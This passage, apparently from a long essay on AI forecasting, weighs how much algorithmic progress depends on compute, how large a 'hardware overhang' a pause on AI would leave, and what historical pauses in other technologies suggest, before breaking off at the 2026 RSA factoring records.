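Forethought made a similar calculation from an earlier version of the study. With compute growing as it did, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that slower progress came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

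The total is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would put the total between 485 and 35,860, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value. The abstract for the study's 2026 conference presentation gives 6,930, about twice the figure in the latest version. The share due to scale-dependent changes is more stable, at close to 90% in both the abstract and the latest version.

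The LSTM exponent is a particular weakness. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Epoch AI also objects to extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, since the effect of scale might change over that range. The study ends in 2023 and doesn't cover post-training or reasoning. Epoch AI notes that models improved a good deal over the following years, including a period with little growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

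Gains from better data can also depend on scale, but they can shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped small models but became harmful with enough compute.

### Progress relative to what?

Scale-dependent gains make the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the older method chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same method but more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. They assume that its advantage over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at a factor of 2. The table starts from an invented advantage over the LSTM of a factor of 1,000.

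| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 2,660 | 2 |

Algorithms improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense Transformers. Both figures are correct, and nobody has invented anything since the first year. An analyst who sees only the LSTM comparison might forecast that progress will continue after compute stops growing, when it would stop at once.

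The figure of zero assumes a constant factor of 2, which is probably too simple. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one estimating a gain of a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute. The rate measured against dense Transformers would then be above zero, though it would still come from larger training runs.

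### Gains that help at every scale

Sanderson and colleagues call an advance *compute-independent* if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and *compute-dependent* if it helps little, or does harm, until compute is high. They classify FlashAttention, layer normalisation and a newer method of encoding word positions as compute-independent, and Transformers and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent.

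Sanderson and colleagues tested several compute-independent and compute-dependent advances by training small language models at two sizes. The compute-independent advances together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones. They conclude that restrictions on hardware would slow language model progress but could not stop it.

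They also point to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips and performed similarly or worse. DeepSeek-V3 is a poor example of compute-independent progress because it uses a mixture-of-experts design, which is a compute-dependent method. It does show that a developer with limited hardware can benefit from such methods if it already has enough compute to use them.

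The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both found modest gains in small models, and both treat the Transformer's gain as dependent on scale. A 3.5-fold gain is useful, and it would be available under a strict limit on compute. But it is far smaller than 22,000-fold, and tests at two small model sizes can't establish that the gain stays the same in a training run millions of times larger.

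### Chess programs and bigger computers

Some methods become practical only once computers are fast enough, and programmers often write for the machines they have, as they did with SAT solvers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment to divide progress in chess engines among better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

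He proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. The first measures how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one running on a computer of its own time. The second measures how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one running on a modern computer. In his hypothetical example, the new program needs 1% of the old computer's compute, a 100-fold gain, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's compute. The 100-fold gain is improvement at the task the old program was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 in the 10,000 is adaptation to larger computers.

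Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the second match with Rebel 6.0, a program from the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against a recent version of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, so the match could not show how large the gap was. He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while a good home computer had become about 8 times faster. That is five doublings from algorithms and three from hardware, so algorithms account for 63% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. In rating points, Hippke put their share at 50 to 70%, depending on which rating list he used.

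This measures software against hardware but leaves Christiano's third factor unresolved, because it covers only one of his two matches for this pair of programs. The games were also all fast, at 30 seconds or less. The newer Stockfish evaluates positions with a neural network, and one reader argued that the largest gains in game-playing programs came when new hardware made neural networks practical, rather than from new algorithms. If so, part of the 32-fold gain comes from adaptation to new hardware.

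Another reader questioned whether chess can tell us much about AI. Chess programs have improved steadily through many small tricks, which makes them easy to study but unlike fields that were transformed by a single idea. Language models have had such ideas, but some became useful only once models were larger. Epoch AI's essay suggests that training GPT-2 to reason at length, or to follow human preferences, would probably have been a waste of time. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing from it.

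### The compute that research uses

New algorithms also depend on compute because researchers have to test them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute the experiments in the original papers took for 36 inventions used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. The Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the inventions needed almost no FLOP, often because they compute the same result more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips, since a method for dividing work among GPUs can only be tested on a large number of them.

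Among the other inventions, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold a year. Both grew faster than computation per dollar, which Barnett estimates grew 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then asked which inventions would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half needed no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But if the trends continue, a typical new invention in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, so limits would matter more.

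Half of the inventions may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The training runs that introduced the Transformer would have fit easily within either limit, but most of its benefit appears only in far larger runs. A limit on compute could therefore allow the discovery while preventing most of its benefit.

Barnett's figures omit failed experiments, earlier research that an invention builds on, and most later tests at full size, which can be expensive. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale" but not at large scale. Researchers may also discard a method that does poorly in a small test but would have done well in a large one. On the other hand, the figures reflect how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful. With less, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon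 weak ideas sooner.

### Can researchers replace compute?

If chips became scarce, a laboratory might make up for it with more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if extra amounts of one soon become useless without the other. A standard formula covers both cases:

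research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

σ is the *elasticity of substitution*. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labour. Suppose compute and labour both start at 1, and compute then stays fixed while labour grows.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
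|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity is 2, a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing can still increase its research effort enormously by adding researchers, but if it is 0.5, the laboratory can at most double its effort. Algorithmic progress would continue even then, because a constant level of effort would keep producing discoveries, but it would slow down if good ideas became harder to find.

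In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on compute, the two are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

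But an experiment may need to be nearly as large as a leading training run to be informative, and those runs have grown quickly. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with the number of such experiments in place of raw compute:

near-frontier experiments = constant × research compute ÷ compute of a leading training run

Compute became cheaper, but an experiment of this size became more expensive, and its price rose faster than pay. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

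The data are too limited to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For most of them, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate, because the assumption fixes the very ratio the estimate is meant to examine.

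The question matters more if AI systems do the research, because a more efficient algorithm then lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If labour and compute are substitutes, algorithmic progress could keep accelerating on fixed compute, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, it could keep accelerating only if each proportional improvement made the next one easier. That would mean progress accelerates even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a milder version of the argument from Epoch AI, in which complementary inputs allow a burst of acceleration until compute runs short. Nobody has a good estimate of how long the burst would last.

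Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They too think the answer depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to leading training runs. Barnett's data suggest that experiments have grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year compared with about fivefold for training runs since 2020. That favours substitution, but he left out full-size tests, which are the most likely to keep pace with training runs.

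Some direct evidence also suggests that planning can replace experiments. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), an AI research system that planned its work before testing anything achieved comparable or better results than another system on six tasks, with 112 attempts instead of 158. Both had the same budget of one million tokens per task. Unlike a human researcher, an AI system needs more compute to think for longer, so the planning took up part of that budget and replaced one use of compute with another.

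The effect of a halt in compute growth also depends on which compute stops growing. If all of it does, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, and extra researchers help only as far as they can substitute for experiments. If a government limits only the size of training runs, research compute can keep growing, and laboratories can run more experiments at the largest permitted size. They might then discover methods faster, while the Transformer and other existing scale-dependent methods would yield no further gains.

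## Overhang and how the split determines its size

A limit on AI can hold back compute, algorithms or both. Whatever keeps improving while the limit is in place may become useful all at once when the limit ends. This stored improvement is the overhang, and its size depends on how much of normal progress comes from the part that kept improving. "Hardware overhang" has had two meanings, and this description fits only the newer one.

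### Two meanings of hardware overhang

In the older meaning of overhang, hardware is already plentiful when somebody finds the missing design for a powerful AI system. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular argument that cheap computers as powerful as the human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg's summary of that work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), pointed out that a billionfold rise in hardware capacity since 1970 had not made AI a billion times better. Progress may depend on rare insights that faster computers and more researchers can do little to speed up. In that case, hardware would keep improving long after it was powerful enough to run such a system.

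For example, suppose that computation per dollar doubles every two years, and that the missing idea arrives 20 years after a suitable computer becomes affordable. The budget that would have run one system at the start of that period could then run about 1,000 copies. If the idea comes first, its developers have to spend nearly all they can afford on the first system, which leaves little hardware for copies. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive either early and gradually or late and suddenly.

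Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom described the same "computing overhang" in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a second resource, the text people have already written, which a capable AI could read very quickly. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the book, replied that AI had probably used up both resources already and that each could help only once.

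According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of digital text were available for training. By May 2026, demand for AI chips had outgrown supply, and even four-year-old H100s were becoming more expensive to rent. The leading companies still have some room to expand their share of compute, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

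The newer meaning concerns a situation in which a government halts AI development, or limits the largest training runs, while hardware keeps improving. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they were allowed to, and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposes a similar definition. Its writer had asked some friends what the term meant and got several different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer considers that definition useless because almost any amount of hardware would be enough with good enough methods.

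The two meanings involve different kinds of pause. An *endogenous pause* happens when the technology itself becomes harder to improve, as when researchers lack a crucial idea. An *exogenous pause* has an outside cause, such as a war or a law. Logarithmic shares are of little use for endogenous pauses, because extra compute can't replace an idea that a system needs in order to work. In an exogenous pause, the technology already works, and more compute would improve it as before.

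### A modern chess program on old computers

Chess offers a way to measure the older kind of overhang. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,850. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested how little computing power a much later program, Stockfish 8, needs to reach that rating. He made the program search fewer positions per move, as it would on a slower computer, and had it play thousands of games against older programs and other slowed-down versions of itself. He concluded that a 486 home computer from 1994 would have been enough.

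Hippke had estimated the speed of old computers from general processor ratings. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) instead used measurements of Stockfish running on old processors, which moved the estimated date when a home computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their own day reached his level only in about 2006. So for roughly ten years, ordinary computers were fast enough to match the champion, but nobody had written a good enough program.

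Hippke's figures also show how many copies the spare hardware could have run. Stockfish 8 is rated 3,302 when it searches 17.5 million positions per move. It is rated 2,977 with 137,000 positions and 2,802 with 68,000, so Kasparov's level takes about 83,000. A 2.4 GHz Athlon 64, a home-computer chip of the mid-2000s, searches 17.5 million positions in 22.5 seconds. In that time it could have chosen one move in each of about 200 games at Kasparov's level. This assumes that computer chess ratings are comparable with human ones, but even if that assumption is off by a lot, the chip could have run many copies.

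Old hardware doesn't suit every new design. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor, and some networks need more memory than old machines have. The overhang also shrinks on very slow computers. Halving the number of positions it searched lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points at the top of Hippke's range but by 335 at the bottom.

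The computers of 1997 could have run Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016, but they might have been too slow to develop it. Its programmers test changes by having it play thousands of fast games. Some of the insight missing in 1997 may therefore have depended on better hardware, in which case the test overestimates how much a good idea alone could have achieved then.

### The share that a pause stores up

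The car from the first section shows how the newer kind of overhang works. A racing team was going to raise its top speed from 223 to 447 km/h by fitting an engine four times as powerful and halving the drag area of the body. Suppose a ban stops the team for as long as these upgrades would have taken, but engine makers quadruple the power anyway because they have other customers. When the ban ends, the team puts the new engine into the old body and reaches 355 km/h. The ratio of power to drag area has risen by two of the three doublings the team missed, so the team immediately recovers two thirds of the missed progress, which is the engine's logarithmic share. The last third requires a better body, which nobody has designed.

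The same reasoning works for any technology where gains from design and gains from the input multiply. Suppose design normally improves by a factor of *d* each year and the input by a factor of *i*, and a pause of *T* years stops progress in design but not in the input.

progress missed = (d × i)^T

gain available at once = i^T

share recoverable at once = ln(i^T) ÷ ln((d × i)^T) = ln i ÷ (ln d + ln i)

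This is the input's share of logarithmic progress. The pause leaves no overhang if all progress comes from design (*i* = 1), and the overhang is complete if all progress comes from the input (*d* = 1). The share doesn't depend on the length of the pause, which cancels out, but the jump at the end is far larger after a ten-year pause than after a one-year pause.

Suppose a halt in AI lasts five years, with illustrative yearly growth factors of 3 for algorithms and 4.1 for compute. The 4.1 is the product of a 1.3-fold increase in computation per dollar and a roughly 3.15-fold increase in spending. Without the halt, effective compute would grow 12.3-fold a year, or about 280,000-fold over the five years.

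Suppose first that chips get cheaper during the halt but developers' budgets stay fixed. The first training run afterwards costs the same as the last one before, and it uses 1.3⁵, or 3.7 times, as much compute. The share recovered is:

ln 1.3 ÷ ln 12.3 = 0.262 ÷ 2.510 ≈ 10%

Now suppose that the stock of chips devoted to AI also keeps growing on trend, perhaps because companies need them to run existing models. A developer can then use 4.1⁵, or about 1,160 times, as much compute as soon as the halt ends:

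ln 4.1 ÷ ln 12.3 = 1.411 ÷ 2.510 ≈ 56%

Other cases lie between these two. Epoch AI notes that the stock of chips can keep growing for years under flat spending, because buyers add new chips to those they already have. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A stock that had just tripled would grow 8.8-fold over five years of flat spending if no chips wore out. If the largest training run used the same fraction of this stock as before, developers would recover 17% of the lost ground.

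| What happens to compute during a five-year halt | Compute available at the end | Share recoverable at once | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 × | 0% | 5.0 years |
| Chips get cheaper, training budgets stay fixed | 3.7 × | 10% | 4.5 years |
| Spending on new chips stays flat | 8.8 × | 17% | 4.1 years |
| Compute stays on trend | 1,160 × | 56% | 2.2 years |

The last column gives the distance from the old trend just after the pause, in years of normal progress. AI Impacts describes two simple models. In one, developers catch up with an underlying curve. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a pause of *t* years leaves developers *t* years behind the old trend. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere in between. By this calculation, a pause leaves them behind by *t* multiplied by the share of progress that can't be recovered at once.

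Whether people keep buying chips has the largest effect, but the rate of algorithmic progress also matters. With Epoch AI's more recent annual growth factors of 5 for compute and 1.49 for computation per dollar, the figures of 10% and 56% become 15% and 59%. If, at those same rates, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the figures fall from 15% and 59% to 10% and 41%.

### A jump, faster growth and a return to trend

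An overhang makes a jump possible, but developers may take time to use it. In the case where compute stays on trend, suppose they move to the larger training runs over two years. Effective compute then grows about 420-fold a year instead of 12.3-fold, and afterwards returns to its normal rate. This faster than usual progress after a pause is called *catch-up growth*. It brings effective compute to the same level as an immediate jump would have, still 2.2 years behind the old trend.

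Heninger's sketch of overhang for AI Impacts shows a full return to trend, which would require more than spare chips because the halt also prevented a 243-fold improvement in algorithms. To make up for this over the next five years, researchers would have to improve algorithms ninefold a year instead of threefold. That is conceivable if easy ideas have piled up or if larger experiments speed up discovery, but the stored compute doesn't guarantee it.

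People who fear that a pause would backfire want researchers to have time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that an overhang takes away much of this time only if developers use it up within months, or a year at most. If using it up takes as long as ordinary progress through the same levels of capability, researchers lose no time.

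A government could also spread out the release by raising the limit gradually, which AI Impacts prefers to ending it all at once. Suppose the government limits the size of training runs for five years, then lets the limit rise tenfold a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest runs would by then use about 1,160 times as much compute as the limit allows. Because that trend grows 4.1-fold a year, the limit takes about eight years to catch up with it. If algorithms improve threefold a year during that time, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, which is faster than normal but avoids a sudden jump.

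### Continued research and gains from scale

A halt on all algorithm research would be hard to enforce because many experiments need only a few chips. If research continues at half its normal pace on a logarithmic scale, algorithms improve about 1.7-fold each year (the square root of 3) instead of 3-fold. Half of their 44% share is then also available when the halt ends. If compute stays on trend, this raises the recoverable total from 56% to 78%, or to 100% if research continues at full pace.

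The size of the jump depends on whether developers may use the new methods during the pause. Under a complete ban on new models, five years of research at half pace would produce a 16-fold gain, which would take effect only when the ban ended, together with the 1,160-fold rise in compute. If the policy limited only the largest training runs, developers would use the better methods in the models they were still allowed to train. Effective compute would then rise 16-fold during the pause and 1,160-fold at the end. Both policies lead to the same final level, but the jump is smaller under the second.

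A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* reached a much larger figure for a pause of only three years. He multiplied 64 for better chips, 64 for algorithms and 8 for spending to get about 32,000. The factor for chips assumes three new generations of gaming GPUs in three years, each four times as fast as the last. With yearly factors of 1.3 for computation per dollar, 3 for algorithms and his own 2 for spending, the total is about 475. He also counted the gain from algorithms as part of the jump, but he expected the pause to limit only the largest runs, so developers could use many of the new methods before it ended.

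Scale-dependent gains enlarge the overhang even if all research stops, because existing methods save more compute in larger runs. If such gains make up 63% of algorithmic progress, as the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues imply, the yearly factor of 3 splits into a factor of 2 from scaling up existing methods and a factor of 1.5 from new methods that help at any scale. Only the 1.5 stops when research stops. If compute stays on trend, the recoverable share is:

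(ln 4.1 + ln 2) ÷ ln 12.3 ≈ 84%

If the only change is that chips get cheaper, training runs grow much less and realize less of the scale-dependent gain, so the share rises only from 10% to 16%.

| What happens to algorithms during the halt | Share recoverable if training budgets stay fixed | Share recoverable if compute stays on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Research stops, and gains are the same at every scale | 10% | 56% |
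| Research stops, and 63% of the gains depend on scale | 16% | 84% |
| Research continues at half pace | 32% | 78% |
| Research continues at full pace | 54% | 100% |

If progress since 2023 has come more from better data, the second row exaggerates the overhang. The last two rows may also exaggerate it, because algorithmic progress probably can't continue at full pace when researchers are limited to small experiments. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or become the best choice, only at larger scales, so these researchers may not find them.

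### Limits on chips while algorithms improve

A government could instead limit the supply of chips while research continues. Suppose that for five years the world's AI developers can use only the chips they already own. Most new methods will run on those chips immediately, so the gains appear during the limit instead of accumulating. Lifting the limit doesn't produce an immediate jump either, because manufacturers first have to make the chips. Another reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* prefers this kind of pause, arguing that software developers can make up lost time far more easily than the owners of a chip factory that opens five years late. AI Impacts likewise doesn't count policies that make compute more expensive among those that create an overhang.

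The design gains that do accumulate are those that need larger training runs. Imagine that researchers invent a method during the limit that is no better than the old one on the chips they have, but gains from scale as the Transformer did compared with LSTMs. To match it, the old method's compute would have to rise in proportion to the new method's compute raised to the power of 1.39. When the limit ends and compute again grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute grows by:

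4.1^1.39 ≈ 7.1-fold a year

That does not count any further inventions. After five years the method provides a 16-fold gain that was unavailable while chips were scarce. Progress is faster than it would be with the old method, but there is no jump. If the government had instead limited the size of training runs and left chip production alone, developers would have 1,160 times as much compute available at once, and they would also get the 16-fold gain on their first full-size run.

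A limit on chips probably slows algorithmic research too, so fewer unused gains build up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that developers may find it harder to get the compute they need to test new algorithms. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress.

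## Historical pauses and what followed them

The estimates of overhang in AI assume that improvements in an input pile up during a pause and become usable when the pause ends. Heninger looked for this pattern in other technologies, in the same AI Impacts survey that separated design from input. He went through several hundred graphs from two collections. AI Impacts' study of sudden technological jumps has 21 cases, most of which list only record performances. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and output over time.

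He looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he saw that shape, he looked for the cause, and he counted a case only if something outside the technology had stopped progress and better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised. He concluded that no good example exists. Many graphs had no clear trend, and in many others growth after a pause was no faster than before. Sudden jumps were uncommon and more likely to follow a period of acceleration than a pause.

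Some readers thought Heninger's own cases contradicted him. One reader would have preferred a summary saying that one case had barely matched. Heninger replied that the cases he described only resembled overhang, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like it.

Part of the disagreement is about how strict the test should be. Heninger looked for a full return to trend, but a better input restores only part of the missed progress, as it did for the racing team. A technology with a partial overhang would jump, then improve at its old pace while staying somewhat below the old trend line. A search for full recoveries could easily miss that partial catch-up.

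### Land speed records

The closest match was the land speed record, the highest average speed of any vehicle over a measured kilometre or mile. It reached about 370 mph in August 1939, and then the Second World War stopped record attempts. The next record, 394 mph, came in 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. By the end of 1965 the record was just above 600 mph.

Heninger attributes this burst to the jet engine. During the war, industry turned to military work and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963.

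This case has an outside cause, an input that kept improving, and faster growth afterwards. But the record did not quite reach the trend of 1920 to 1940, and it stalled again after two years. A partial overhang would look much like this, since racers can switch from piston engines to jets only once. Going from 394 to 600 mph takes about 3.5 times as much power for a given drag area, according to the top-speed formula. Design also helped, because a jet pushes the car directly, so designers no longer had to transmit all that power through the wheels.

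But the war explains only the first years of the pause. After 1945 people were free to attempt the record, but they lacked the better engine. The burst came when it became available, 18 years later. In the AI scenario, by contrast, developers could buy better chips as soon as the ban ended.

Few people were trying to break the land speed record, either. Heninger notes that even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. He thinks somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more, which would have made progress smoother. After an earlier pause, the record resumed growing at its old pace but did not catch up with its previous trend.

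### Optical fibres and particle accelerators

The graph for optical fibres looks most like Heninger's sketch of overhang. It shows the bandwidth-distance product, the rate at which a fibre carries data multiplied by the distance the signal can travel. The product rose steadily, levelled off, and then jumped back to its old trend, which continued for at least another decade.

The pause came from within the technology itself. According to a history by Govind Agrawal that Heninger cites, the trend consists of several S-curves, one for each generation of the technology. Each generation improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as engineers exhausted its possibilities. Most new generations needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain than the others.

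Particle accelerators followed a similar course between 1920 and 2010. The record collision energy rose in three S-curves, beginning around 1930, 1945 and 1970. Each design gave diminishing returns until physicists replaced it with another. Switching from Van de Graaff generators to cyclotrons, for instance, could raise the energy by several orders of magnitude, but only after physicists had built several machines of the new type. World War II may have affected the break around 1945, but Heninger thinks technical causes explain the whole pattern.

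The cause of a pause affects the growth that follows it. An endogenous pause ends when somebody finds a better design, so the burst afterwards includes the gain from that design as well as from whatever accumulated during the pause. When a ban ends, developers have only what accumulated while it was in force. The fibre graph therefore can't show how much they would gain after a ban.

### Alcohol and nuclear power

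The United States banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. American industry became much more efficient in those years, and producers abroad kept making alcohol on a large scale, so American brewers and distillers might have been able to restart at a much lower cost.

Heninger could not find out whether the cost of alcohol fell over the course of Prohibition. Before Prohibition, officials collected the wholesale prices of particular goods, while the later figures give total spending or total production. A continuous price series exists for industrial alcohol, but that was never banned. Estimates show that Americans drank less just after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a large fall in cost. This is weak evidence, since 1933 was one of the worst years of the Great Depression and many people had less to spend.

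Cost data exist for nuclear power, but the pause has not ended. Reactors became steadily cheaper to build in the United States in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates argue that more reasonable rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Heninger points out that if the overhang model applied, advocates should expect reactors to become about a million times cheaper, because costs would fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

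That trend comes from only four years of data, 1963 to 1966, and implies that costs fell by about 18% a year. If it had continued, a reactor that cost $1 billion in 1966 would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. Heninger doubts that the trend would have lasted that long.

The split between design and input offers another reason to expect less. Much of the saving in the 1960s probably came from better designs and construction experience, which both depend on people continuing to build reactors. Steel, concrete and construction labour have not become thousands of times cheaper in the meantime. One reader saw an overhang in design, because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. He expected growth to be slow while the industry recovered its workforce and suppliers, and then to speed up. Nobody has tested any of these predictions, so the case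 shows only what advocates expect to happen when a restriction ends.

### Warships after the naval treaties

Readers of the survey proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a counterexample. The treaty limited the navies of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It largely stopped the construction of new battleships and capped the size and guns of the few still built. The limits lapsed in 1936, and within a decade the United States had a far larger fleet than ever before.

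The reader who argued this most fully focused on aircraft carriers. While the treaties held back shipbuilding, aircraft gained stronger engines and better aerodynamics, and pilots learned to operate from ships. The United States entered the war with seven full-sized carriers and one small escort carrier, then built 27 full-sized carriers and 114 escort carriers. If an escort carrier counts as 30% of a full-sized one, the country built the equivalent of 61.2 full-sized carriers, more than eight times the 7.3 it started with. The navy's total tonnage grew 5.8-fold between 1940 and 1945.

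Heninger looked into the example and found tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He then consulted the writer of a naval history blog, who persuaded him not to trust them. They mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no available dataset for the period was accurate even to within a factor of two.

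He also thinks an industrial country's tonnage depends mostly on the international situation, so better data would not have settled the matter. When war threatens, governments spend a larger share of national income on ships. The United States would have built a huge fleet for a war with Japan whether or not a treaty had restrained it earlier.

The second argument is stronger. The American expansion was large even after allowing generously for errors in the data, but it coincided with an enormous rise in spending. Tonnage also measures how much shipbuilding took place and does not show whether ships of a given cost had improved. Showing an overhang would require comparing the 1945 fleet with the fleet the same wartime budget would have bought if the treaties had never existed. The better aircraft would have been available in both cases.

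The pause was also incomplete. The Americans improved their ships within the weight limits, the British used a loophole, the Italians understated their ships' weight, and Japan eventually left the treaty. Much of naval design therefore kept advancing, as AI algorithms might under a limit on the largest training runs.

### Games chips and neural networks

One reader told Heninger that the history of AI itself contains overhangs, because new hardware has often let researchers quickly beat the best existing results. The best-known case involves GPUs, which were designed for video games. A game does similar arithmetic for millions of pixels, so GPUs perform many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012 AlexNet's developers trained the network in less than a week on two GPUs made for gamers.

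Gamers had paid for the improvement in the input, much as airlines and air forces had paid for the jet engine. But no outside event had stopped research on neural networks. Many researchers had lost interest because other methods worked as well or better. The ImageNet photographs AlexNet learned from also date only from 2009. This case fits the older meaning of overhang, with data as well as design missing.

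AlexNet came only five years after Nvidia released general programming tools for GPUs in 2007. Before then, programmers found the chips awkward to use for anything but graphics. There was also no old trend to regain, since the annual contest in which AlexNet competed began only in 2010. Training compute has kept growing rapidly for more than a decade since AlexNet, far longer than a burst of catching up would last, and in recent years mainly because of higher spending. The existing stock of games chips made the first step cheap, but it can't explain such prolonged growth.

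### The factoring records of 2026

In 1991 the security company RSA published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to find the primes. RSA encryption depends on this task being difficult. From February 2020 the largest number anyone had factored was 829 bits long, or 250 decimal digits. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored one of 862 bits. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor one of 896 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two primes.

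All three used the same basic method, the number field sieve, which searches for a vast number of useful relations between numbers and then combines them by solving a huge system of equations. The search takes most of the computing and can be split into independent pieces. In 2020 it took 2,450 of the roughly 2,700 core-years, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). A core-year is a year's work by one core of an ordinary processor.

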